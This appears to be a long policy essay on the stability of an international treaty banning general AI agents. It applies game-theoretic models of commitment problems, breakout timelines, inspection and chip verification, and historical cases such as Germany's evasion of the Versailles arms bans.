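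Nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb quickly without having one, suggests how states might react to this kind of capacity. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid it. *Thomas Schelling on the impossibility of nuclear disarmament* (Utopia, You Are Standing in It, 2014) calls it the "Japan Option", because Japan has the skills and nuclear material to build a weapon soon after deciding to. *Reaching Zero* (The Nation) cites a State Department count of about fifty other countries that could build one. Most of them never have, so a state can live for decades beside a neighbour that could build a bomb.

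But latency has also provoked attacks. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, found in *Influence Without Arms* (2024) that latency strengthens deterrence and brings influence, but can also trigger conflict and arms races. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025, after Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Nobody has bombed Japan's, although Japan has tonnes of separated plutonium. Japan is allied with the United States and has long cooperated with inspectors, while Iran had hidden nuclear sites from them.

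By that comparison, the leader's behaviour would matter as much as its tools. A leader that let inspectors into its largest data centres would be less alarming than one that had the same tools and kept inspectors out. But the inspectors' job would be harder than it is with uranium, because they can measure how far a country has enriched uranium but have no comparable measure of how many months a chip-design program or an old training script would take off an agent project. The leader could offer to dismantle its reserve data centres and delete its old training code. That would slow any breakout by the leader, but the leader would also need more warning to respond to a laggard that cheated.

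## Can a treaty hold while the balance of power is shifting?

A treaty can survive a slow shift in the balance of power because the rising state can keep making concessions to the declining one. A large, sudden shift can break a treaty that both states would rather keep, even if neither is greedy and each knows exactly how strong the other is. The laggard has a reason to race early if the leader's tools are pulling ahead, and the leader has a reason to leave if the laggard is catching up.

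The value of staying in a treaty depends on what the other state will be able to demand in ten years, and no state can make a reliable promise about that today. Most models of AI races treat this value as fixed and compare it with a single gamble on defection.

### Why a good deal can fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes go to war. War is expensive, so there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting costs each of them $20. War is then worth $30 on average to each state, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

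States may fight because they hide how strong or determined they are, hoping to get better terms, and then misjudge each other. Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal that is good for both states fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. A state that is growing stronger would promise not to exploit its future strength, since the promise might spare it a war now. But once it is stronger, it can demand more, and the other state will have to give way. Both states expect this, so the weakening one may fight while it still has a decent chance of winning.

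Fearon's main example is Europe before 1914, when German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with Austria's. But a stronger Russia could have pushed harder there despite any promise, and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon stresses that the weakening state fears the peace it will have to live with, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

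In an AI treaty, the equivalent of war is leaving the treaty and racing to build a general agent. Like war, a race is expensive and risky, and its winner might be able to dictate terms. Under the treaty, a leader whose tools kept improving could charge more for its medicines, refuse to sell chips or press territorial disputes harder. A laggard that could no longer win a race would have to accept such treatment.

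### When the laggard should race

Fearon's model gives a condition under which the laggard should race at once. Suppose the benefits at stake, such as trade and influence, are worth 1 in each period. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value of next period's benefits relative to this period's, so the benefits over all periods are worth 1/(1 − δ). The laggard's chance of winning a race is q₁ now and q₂ in every later period. A race reduces each state's payoff by c, and the winner takes all the benefits from then on.

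- If the laggard races now, it expects q₁/(1 − δ) − c.
- If it waits, the leader can give it at most 1 in the present period. After that, the leader will offer only enough to stop it racing. That is worth q₂/(1 − δ) − c at the time, and δ times as much today.

The laggard therefore races if

q₁/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ[q₂/(1 − δ) − c].

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and writing the leader's chances as p₁ = 1 − q₁ and p₂ = 1 − q₂ gives Fearon's condition:

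δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

The treaty fails if the leader's chance of winning is about to rise too much relative to the harm a race would do to the laggard.

Take δ = 0.8, which makes the future worth four times the present period, and let racing cost 0.3. If the laggard's chance of winning is 0.4 today, racing now is worth 5(0.4) − 0.3 = 1.7. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 4q₂ − 0.3, counting the later cost of racing as 0.3 in today's terms. The treaty fails if the laggard expects its chance to fall below 0.25. (Fearon discounts the later cost like everything else, which moves the threshold to 0.235.)

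This calculation favors the treaty by assuming that the leader hands over all the benefits of the present period, which no real leader would do. It also disfavors the treaty by assuming that the leader later keeps everything the two states save by not racing. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead considers the most the strengthening state could credibly offer, which is everything beyond what it could win for itself in a race. The table shows how low the laggard's later chance must fall before the treaty fails.

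| Laggard's share of the present benefits | Leader keeps the later savings | Laggard keeps the later savings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Below 25% | Below 10% |
| 70% | Below 32.5% | Below 17.5% |
| 40% | Below 40% | Below 25% |

In the bottom row, the laggard gets a share equal to its present chance of winning. If the leader also keeps all the savings, any expected decline makes the laggard race.

Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the states would save by not fighting. He measures a state's power by what it could secure alone, here by racing. Out of a total of 5, the leader could secure 5(0.6) − 0.3 = 2.7 and the laggard 5(0.4) − 0.3 = 1.7, so a deal saves the remaining 0.6. If the laggard's chance of winning were about to drop from 40% to 5%, the leader's later race would be worth 4(0.95) − 0.3 = 3.5 today. That rise of 0.8 is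 more than the 0.6 saved, so no deal could hold. If the chance were about to drop only to 15%, the rise would be 0.4, and a deal would be possible.

### How fast is too fast?

A given fall in the laggard's chance of winning does less damage to the treaty when it is gradual. Suppose the chance drops from 40% to 10%. If this happens in one period, the treaty fails. If the chance goes from 40% to 30%, then 20%, then 10%, the leader can keep the laggard in the treaty by giving it 74% of the benefits in the first period, 64% in the second, 54% in the third and 4% from then on. At the start, these shares are worth exactly as much to the laggard as racing, and the leader is better off than it would be by racing. A stable treaty could therefore give the laggard large benefits early on and very small ones forever after.

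A more patient laggard is harder to satisfy. A government with a discount factor of 0.8 a year cares little about the future. At 0.95, the present year carries only a twentieth of the total weight, so even all of this year's benefits do little to make up for a worse position in every later year. The laggard would then race if it expected its chance of winning to fall from 40% to below about 37% within a year.

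That result arises partly from treating the losses from racing as a fixed amount, which looks trivial beside a long future. Powell prefers to assume that fighting destroys a fraction d of all later benefits. If both states are very patient and the weakening state gets all the benefit of avoiding a fight, it will fight only if its chance of winning is going to fall by more than d/(1 − d). Suppose a race carries a 15% chance of a catastrophe that leaves nobody with anything, in line with the risk Roussel and colleagues assumed for a racing winner. The laggard would then race only if its chance of winning were going to fall by more than about 18 percentage points. If the risk were 50%, no fall would be large enough. A government that takes the danger of general agents seriously can therefore tolerate a much larger shift in power than one that dismisses it.

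### Which state is tempted to leave?

The state that is losing ground has the reason to race, and that state may be the leader. Suppose the treaty sets a common ceiling on tools and the laggard is catching up. If the leader has a 60% chance of winning a race now, its expected payoff from racing is 5(0.6) − 0.3 = 2.7. By the same arithmetic as before, it should leave the treaty if it expects its chance of winning to fall below 50%.

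A stronger leader is even harder to keep in the treaty. A leader with an 80% chance of winning should leave if it expects its chance to fall below 75%, and one with a 90% chance should leave if it expects a fall below 87.5%. The laggard can offer the stronger leader little, because a state that already expects 90% of the benefits gains only the remaining 10% by taking all of them for one period. But a laggard with only a 20% chance would stay in if the leader gave it all the present benefits, even if it were about to lose any chance of winning.

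A treaty may be at greater risk when the lagging state is catching up than when it is falling further behind. The lagging state would want terms such as a common ceiling and relief from chip controls. These terms would reduce its reasons to cheat but give the leader more reason to withdraw.

Relief from chip controls is also difficult because chips are a source of power, so a laggard that receives them can bargain for more. Fearon describes a similar problem in 1939. Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. But later work by Fearon, which Powell discusses, found that such concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the balance only slightly. By that logic, the leading state should prefer to release chips in small batches.

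Both states could also believe that the balance is shifting against them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong. If the two states also measured the lead differently, each could have a reason to race early.

A weakening state might attack its rival instead of racing it. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest (2026), considers how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is that the United States gives up little by making promises today compared with what it could gain by breaking them once dominant. Another is that intentions change, because new leaders take office and power may change existing leaders. A LessWrong post, *Will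 competition over advanced AI lead to war*, concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful, because a rival would probably have several doubts about the threat. It might doubt that AI can give one state a decisive advantage, that America would gain that advantage, or that America would use it to destroy others. If the rival gave each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier steps were true, it would put the chance of the whole threat at 12.5%. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a book by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, the uncertainty that comes with new leaders or social unrest can also create opportunities for arms control.

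### The cost of standing guard

A treaty can also fail when the balance of power is steady, because deterrence is expensive. Powell notes that most models include the cost of fighting but leave out the cost of deterrence. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship, and wondered whether it might be better to start the war at a time America chose.

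An AI treaty could put states in a similar position. Suppose a race would permanently destroy 5% of the benefits, while under the treaty the two states spend 8% of the benefits every year on inspectors, spies, spare data centres and practised teams. If winning the race would end the need for this spending, at least one patient state would do better by racing. Cheaper verification would therefore make the treaty more stable even if it caught no more cheats.

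Governments may also race for domestic political reasons. Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose a costly fight over a good settlement if fighting improves its chances of staying in power. A leader who had promised voters victory in AI, or whose generals saw the treaty as a surrender, could be in that position.

### What inspections give away

Inspections could ease a state's fear of secret cheating, but governments often refuse them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that they refuse because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that help the other side attack.

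In the model, one state can arm secretly and the other can monitor it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than this limit allows, no deal is possible. An appendix shows that the result also holds when both states can arm.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only cheating, some deal would always work, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would learn of its rival's weapons programme at once and could respond as quickly as it could without a deal. This is less reassuring for AI, because a leader that had closed its agent projects would respond more slowly than one that had never stopped.

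In the most striking case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA reportedly used inspections to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

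Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could see a battleship under construction, whereas limits on aircraft would have required inspectors in factories. Britain resisted such inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem in checking a ban on intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators proposed a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

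The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. States also arm for many other reasons, so fear of inspections did not necessarily cause all of that spending. But the cases are varied enough to suggest that the problem is common.

A tool-only treaty would probably face a severe version of this problem. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Agreements failed for almost every technology that was both hard to distinguish and widely used, including drones and cyber weapons. AI software fits that description. To confirm that a navy's submarine-tracking program was only a narrow tool, an inspector would have to study it closely. Counting chips reveals much less about such programs,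 which is another advantage of the compute limits that MIRI and Aguirre prefer.

A lagging state might worry that inspectors would help the leader plan an attack on its data centres. The leader might worry that inspectors would take home its training methods, which would help the laggard catch up and so give the leader more reason to withdraw. An AI equivalent of the missile sensor could limit what inspectors learn by reporting only whether a training run had broken a limit. A neutral inspectorate could also help if both states trusted it not to leak. However, American spies reportedly penetrated the UN inspectors in Iraq. States may also never use their right to inspect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand inspections of suspicious sites, but that none has ever taken place.

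Even perfect inspections would not solve the problem Fearon describes if the shift in power came from progress the treaty allows. The laggard would see that the leader was complying with the treaty and still pulling further ahead.

### How well does the theory fit history?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if he was right, a list of wars doesn't show how many shifts in power passed peacefully. Fearon thinks fear of Russia's rise made German leaders more willing to risk war, but was not enough on its own to cause the First World War. They seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

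*War Is in the Error Term* objects more generally that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Similarly, the condition for an AI treaty can identify a dangerous period, but a government in that period might still do nothing.

Another criticism, from Leventoğlu and Slantchev's *The Armed Peace* (2007), is that the standard account does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. This criticism is directly relevant to racing. A war can destroy a rival's army, but if two states racing to build agents succeeded within a few months of each other, they would still be rivals, with more dangerous technology and no treaty. Racing makes sense as a way out of the commitment problem only if the winner gains a lasting advantage.

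Fearon doubts that it would. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A loser that kept its deterrent would still have considerable bargaining power. Suppose the winner of the race gets only 70% of the benefits and the loser gets 30%. In the worked example, the treaty would then fail only if the laggard expected its chance of winning to drop from 40% to below about 6%, instead of below 25%.

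Several large shifts in power have happened without war. The United States overtook Britain economically in the late nineteenth century, and Britain made concessions in disputes over Venezuela and Alaska instead of fighting. This fits the theory well, because the shift took decades and Britain could adjust gradually.

The early Cold War fits these models less well. In 1953 the United States had a large nuclear lead that it expected to lose, and the Soviet Union had roughly caught up by the early 1970s. Eisenhower considered a preventive war but did not start one, partly because of the destruction it would have brought to Western Europe. Moral objections to a surprise attack probably also mattered more than they do in these models.

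The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, survived an even more sudden shift in power. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, leaving Russia much weaker. Fearon's model suggests that the declining side should have left early, before the United States could exploit its advantage, but Russia stayed in. The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 and withdrew the following June. Russia had been right to doubt that a stronger United States would keep the treaty, but by then Russia could do little except object.

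## How long would other states have to answer a secret programme?

Russia had six months' warning when the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but a state that builds a banned agent in secret gives none. Whether it gains from cheating depends on how fast it can build the agent, how soon other states find out, and how quickly they can respond.

Suppose a breakout takes 12 months and inspectors discover it after seven. Other states then have a response window of five months in which to act before the breakout succeeds. Rivals that can restart their own programmes in three months lose little, but those that need eight will be too late even though the breakout was detected. Rivals may also find out in time and do nothing, as happened when Germany rearmed in the 1930s.

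### How a follower catches a leader that has stopped

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this race for two countries that agree to pause all frontier AI development. That is a broader ban than a tool-only treaty. The model measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the leader is at F and the follower at F_B, the follower's monthly progress is

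dF_B/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × max(F − F_B, 0).

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at speed a and grows at rate γ as the country adds compute, and φ represents the help that better AI gives to researchers. The second term is diffusion, in which the follower closes a fraction δ of the gap each month by learning from the leader. Diffusion stops when the follower catches up, because there is nothing left to copy.

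A leader that halts therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, it catches up in (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months, where G is the gap when the leader stops, a is the progress the follower's own research adds each month, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. If G is 100 points, a is 3.4 points and δ is 13.3%, the follower starts at 16.7 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if it kept up that speed. But it slows to about 10 points a month with 50 points to go, and to fewer than five with 10 to go, so catching up takes 12 months.

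Gan uses the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up in the full model, fitting the follower's research speed and diffusion rate to them. Both figures come from a worked example, not from measurements, in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes AI forecasts. Six months is close to the current gap between American and Chinese models, but the 12-month catch-up is a judgement.

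Compute keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. Under these assumptions, a follower that starts cheating one year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years would catch up in 5.7 months, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. Inspectors who take ten months to find a project would find one begun at the start of the pause in time, but not one begun a year later.

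### How much monitoring would deter cheating?

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. In the main example, each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances while the other keeps waiting, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Inspectors find secret projects at an average rate of m a month, so their chance of finding one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they find one in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0.

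Cheating then yields 3.2 with probability e^(−mw) and 1.0 otherwise. Complying is at least as good if e^(−mw) is at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%, so m must be at least 0.383/w. With 12 months to find the project, m needs to be only 0.032 findings a month.

This standard is low, because about two-thirds of secret projects would still succeed and inspectors would take 31 months on average to find one. Cheating would not be worthwhile on these payoffs, but a government that thought a rogue agent could kill its citizens would be unlikely to accept those odds. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring.

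The two countries would not accept six times as much monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from the pause compared with a race, and monitoring reduces that gain by 27 × m, so neither would accept an m above 0.056. At that rate, deterrence works only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up, so it fails at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below that. The table shows how far this date moves when one assumption changes.

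| Change to Gan's example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with inspections | Month 25.5 |
| The follower has about 7% of the leader's compute instead of 2% | Month 8.0 |
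| The follower has the leader's compute | Never starts |
| The leader would get 60% of the control in a race instead of 50% | Month 2.9 |

The example also ends at month 31.8, because the pause lasts 36 months and a project begun later could not finish before the leader's scheduled restart.

The row on the follower's compute is a concern if the model is applied to China. In the main example, the follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would support, and China probably has more compute than that. A follower with as much compute as the leader, still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

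The last row shows another form of lock-in. A laggard that expects only 40% of the control gains less from the treaty but as much as before from a successful breakout, so it is more tempted to cheat and less willing to pay for inspectors.

The threat to restart the race must also be believable. In Gan's main example, the chance of catastrophe is 40% if both countries race. In the more dangerous scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's figures, it is 80% at the start of the pause, so a leader that discovered cheating would rather let the follower win than race. Monitoring therefore cannot deter cheating in that scenario until about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

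The mechanism is more convincing than any of these dates. Gan acknowledges that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. Inspectors in the model never raise false alarms, and the cost of monitoring excludes the risk that inspectors will take military secrets home.

In the model, being overtaken also counts as a defeat, though it may not be one. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months. The follower passes the leader's frozen position, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. Cheating would benefit the follower in that case only if it could do something decisive with a temporary lead.

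### What changes if narrow tools keep improving?

Under a tool-only treaty, more compute and better tools could both speed up a cheating state's own research. In the constant-speed example, the follower would catch up in about 8.2 months instead of 12 if tools doubled its research speed. Narrow tools have so far produced much smaller gains.

A secret programme would be harder to detect under a tool-only treaty than during a general pause, when any very large training run is a sign of cheating. States would go on training large models lawfully, and inspectors would have to work out what each one was for.

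But a state that cheated would have less to copy if nobody had built a general agent before the ban. In Gan's model, the follower gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed. By the same equations, and without diffusion, work that would take the leader 12 months at full speed would take this follower about 37 months, or about 18 if it started after two years of growth in compute. Other states would therefore have much longer to respond if they signed the treaty before anyone had built a general agent.

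The leader's tools could help it respond, too. In Gan's example, each month the leader takes to restart shortens the life of the agreement by about four months.

### Plan A's five-year pause

The best-known plan for a long pause is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Under the plan, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and raise a shared ceiling on AI. They pause in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. The project's *AI 2040* calls this a recommendation, not a prediction.

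Five years is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. By the end of it, the follower would be doing its own research 32 times as fast as at the start and, by the constant-speed formula, would catch up in less than a month. For the agreement to last that long, monitoring would have to cost roughly an eighth of what Gan assumes.

Plan A would also make the two countries nearly equal. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, suggests that China would accept partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Parity would remove much of the laggard's grievance, but the leader would no longer have a margin against cheating, since any secret progress would put the cheat ahead. Gan finds that cooperation between equals could last until month 12.4 if a lead worth 12 months of full-speed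 progress were decisive, but could not start if six months were enough.

Astral Codex Ten reports a much longer estimate of more than a decade for a hidden project to gain a decisive advantage. The estimates differ mostly because they make different assumptions about the cheating state's chips. Gan assumes the cheating state uses its whole national programme, which keeps growing. Plan A would put at least 98.5% of each country's chips in data centres that the other side can audit, leaving at most 1.5% for a secret project.

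Gan's assumptions lead to a similar answer for a project that small. With 1% of the leader's compute, the project would do research at a tenth of the leader's speed. If it never got more chips, work that takes the leader 12 months would take it about 14 years. If its compute doubled every six months like everyone else's, the same work would take about three and a half years. Leaked algorithms would shorten both times.

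Plan A is more exposed to a government that expels the inspectors and takes over its own declared data centres. That government would immediately have nearly all its chips, including the many added during years of growth under the treaty. Tom Davidson calls this build-up "dry tinder", according to *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* concedes that a badly run pause could leave the world worse off than before, with the lead gone and more chips in place for a faster takeoff.

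One remedy is to let each country destroy the other's new chips if the deal fails. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises an interview with Kokotajlo, describes kill switches that the rival controls. It also suggests building new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without starting a world war. Neither government seems likely to agree to that while it still hopes to win.

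The other remedy is to limit chips. Plan A lets compute grow but holds back algorithms because algorithms, unlike chips, leak to hidden projects. That makes sense against a small secret project, but it makes an open breakout more dangerous. A tool-only treaty with no cap on data centres would have the same weakness and would lack Plan A's audits.

### Could inspectors find a large secret project?

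Inspectors would check that declared data centres are used as their owners say, and look for undeclared ones. The search is feasible because large training runs need so many chips and so much electricity. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can count chips at the factory and follow them to their buyers. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty caps training runs, also rely on tracking chips.

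The AI Futures Project has estimated how much such a search might miss. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes its estimate for a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal. With 80% confidence, the effort would obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The commenter gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is a tiny share of the chips that Plan A expects the world to have by then but well above Huawei's entire output for 2026. The post itself says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

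Finding a secret programme would get harder with time, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a dangerous system needs. According to Astral Codex Ten, no deal between distrustful states could work once a university's equipment is enough to build one. *A short summary of AI 2040* gives this as one reason not to pause forever, since a longer pause gives a secret project more time to succeed.

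The equipment for monitoring declared data centres is not ready either. Astral Codex Ten expects it to take one or two years to develop. In 2026 the think tank IFP recommended that CAISI help lead a consortium that would build prototypes and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.

Monitoring might be cheap. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. In Gan's example, monitoring uses up 57% of each country's gain from the pause on the first day. If Kokotajlo is even roughly right, the cost of monitoring would not be what ends the agreement at month 18.9, and governments' reluctance to show inspectors their secrets would matter more.

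These estimates are for finding chips. Telling an agent from a tool would be harder. In *Part III* of a study of monitoring devices for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) note that a chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is delivering parcels or bombs.

### Which kind of agreement gives the first cheat the smallest advantage?

Aarne and Petrie study flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed extra processor that would let an AI chip prove what it has computed or block certain computations. They compare two agreements that could use it. In the first, chips only report what they have computed, so any state can break the rules but the others will see it. In the second, chips block banned work, and the rules change only if all or most members sign the update.

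Aarne and Petrie think a system in which chips only report would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules, although enforcement sounds safer. If chips only report, a state that catches another cheating can drop its own limits the same day. If chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly learned to get around them can pull ahead while its rivals are still working out how to remove the limits on their own chips.

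They express the cheat's advantage as h, the first defector's chance of winning the race that follows. Let W be the value of winning compared with that of keeping the agreement, and p the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. Both states stay in if

W × (1 − p) × h < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and p is 10%, the agreement holds as long as h is below 74%. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, h must be below about 56%, so quick detection matters much more.

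The formula treats the two states as equals. If a laggard valued the agreement at only 0.6 but still valued winning at 1.5, it would defect whenever h exceeded 44%. A head start that raised a close rival's chance of winning from 40% to 55% would therefore tempt it to defect, but a distant laggard might stay in the agreement because the same head start would only raise its chance from 20% to 35%.

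If an agreement that relies on reporting collapsed, every state would have large numbers of unrestricted chips, which could set off a sudden race. Aarne and Petrie also concede that such an agreement would be unstable if a few hours of cheating could win a decisive advantage, though they did not find this plausible in 2025.

If the leader had designed the chips, a laggard would have a further reason to prefer reporting, because it might suspect that the leader had kept a way to unlock its own chips or disable everyone else's. Some people already suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states could design the devices together and make each side justify its choices.

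### How much notice should a state give before leaving?

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from a treaty that caps training compute, in case a country outside the treaty suddenly gets enough chips to match the signatories and begins to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. With a much longer notice period, a signatory could still be bound by the treaty when the outsider overtook it.

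Four months' notice is fairly short for withdrawal from a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Finke cites. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, required three months' notice, and the Paris climate agreement requires a year. If no outsider could threaten the signatories, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

States that fear a withdrawing state would want a longer notice period. Under a tool-only treaty, the withdrawing state may already own data centres full of chips for permitted work, so it could begin training an agent the day its notice expired. If it then needed 8.6 months to catch up, four months' notice would give the other states 12.6 months in total to respond.

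A very long notice period could backfire, though, because a dissatisfied lagging state that had to wait two years to leave lawfully might cheat instead. Four months is a reasonable compromise if inspectors keep their access until the last day and the other members can start preparing as soon as the notice arrives.

Finke would also end the treaty after five years unless its members agreed on conditions for relaxing the limits or extended it by two years. A fixed end date reduces the temptation to cheat in the final months, because a secret project would gain little before everyone was free to build. But Finke warns that developers who expected the treaty to lapse could spend those months preparing to race.

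## How did Germany evade the Versailles weapons bans, and why?

Germany evaded the bans mainly by doing the forbidden work in other countries, where Allied inspectors had no right to go. Its generals wanted to overturn the peace of 1919, and they began the evasion before the Allies could have broken any promise to disarm. In December 1926 a newspaper exposed part of the programme, but the Allies still withdrew their inspectors.

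Germany's evasion of Versailles is one of the best-documented cases of a state secretly developing weapons that a treaty had banned. But Versailles disarmed only the losers of the war, whereas a tool-only treaty would ban AI agents for the leading state as well.

### What the treaty banned

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles cut the German army from more than five million men to 100,000, of whom at most 4,000 could be officers. It also dissolved the General Staff, which had planned Germany's wars, and abolished conscription (Article 173). Ordinary soldiers had to volunteer for twelve years, so the army could not build up a large reserve by replacing its recruits every year or two.

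Articles 170 and 171 of the Treaty of Versailles, in a copy from the Mazal Library, banned Germany from importing any arms and from making or importing poison gas, armoured cars and tanks. Germany could have no air force. *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, in the annotated edition of the treaty from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, allowed the navy 15,000 men and six old battleships but no submarines, even for commercial use.

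Some of the bans applied only within Germany. The submarine article, for example, forbade building or acquiring submarines "in Germany". Article 179 was meant to close this gap by barring Germany from sending military missions abroad, but the treaty gave inspectors no way to check compliance outside German territory.

### The secret sites in Russia

Soviet Russia was the natural host because it had taken no part in the peace conference and, like Germany, resented Poland, which had gained land from both countries. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, sent an envoy to Moscow in 1919. The historian Ian Ona Johnson's War on the Rocks article *Sowing the Wind* describes how the envoy's plane crash-landed in Lithuania, where the authorities detained him. He was carrying papers that might have led the Allies to occupy Germany. A junior German officer broke him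 out of jail, and the envoy reached Moscow the following year.

Seeckt first hoped to move whole arms factories to Russia. Johnson, in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, counts 255 agreements that the Red Army worked on with German firms over twelve years, covering weapons plants, technical help and farms. Most of the early factory ventures did badly in a country ruined by civil war. The most important, a Junkers aircraft works outside Moscow, lost heavily. The German army did get ammunition. The editor's preface to Speidel's *Reichswehr und Rote Armee* (1953), a memoir by an air officer involved in the secret work, mentions 300,000 Russian shells, which Germany could not make at home or buy from the Allies.

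In 1925 the army turned to schools and test sites, which were more successful. The largest was a flying school at Lipetsk, southeast of Moscow. The army leased the airfield in April 1925 and trained pilots there from 1926 to 1933. Nearly 1,000 Germans lived at Lipetsk at some point, including mechanics, observers and engineers, but only about 120 trained as fighter pilots. The school cost four million Reichsmarks in 1929, its most expensive year. Almost every German aircraft manufacturer sent prototypes there for testing. In return for the airfield, the Soviet air force could study the aircraft and train its own men alongside the Germans.

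The tank school, Kama, was near Kazan and ran courses from 1929 to 1933. It taught more than 200 students, including Soviet officers as well as Germans. Krupp, Daimler and other companies tested tanks there. The two sides learned from each other. The Germans, for example, copied the three-man turret of a Soviet tank, which let the crew fire faster.

In August 1926, the German and Soviet armies signed a contract for poison gas research. German chemists travelled to Podosinki, on the edge of Moscow, posing as employees of a fictitious agricultural products company. They tested ways of spraying gas from aircraft, but their aim was so poor that the armies moved the work away from the capital. The new site, Tomka, was in the Volga region and operated until the early 1930s. One of its main results was to convince German commanders that gas did not suit the fast-moving warfare they were planning.

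According to Speidel, the participants destroyed most of the paperwork as they went. His account is based on memory, and Johnson's relies heavily on Soviet archives that opened much later.

### Submarines, guns and rockets

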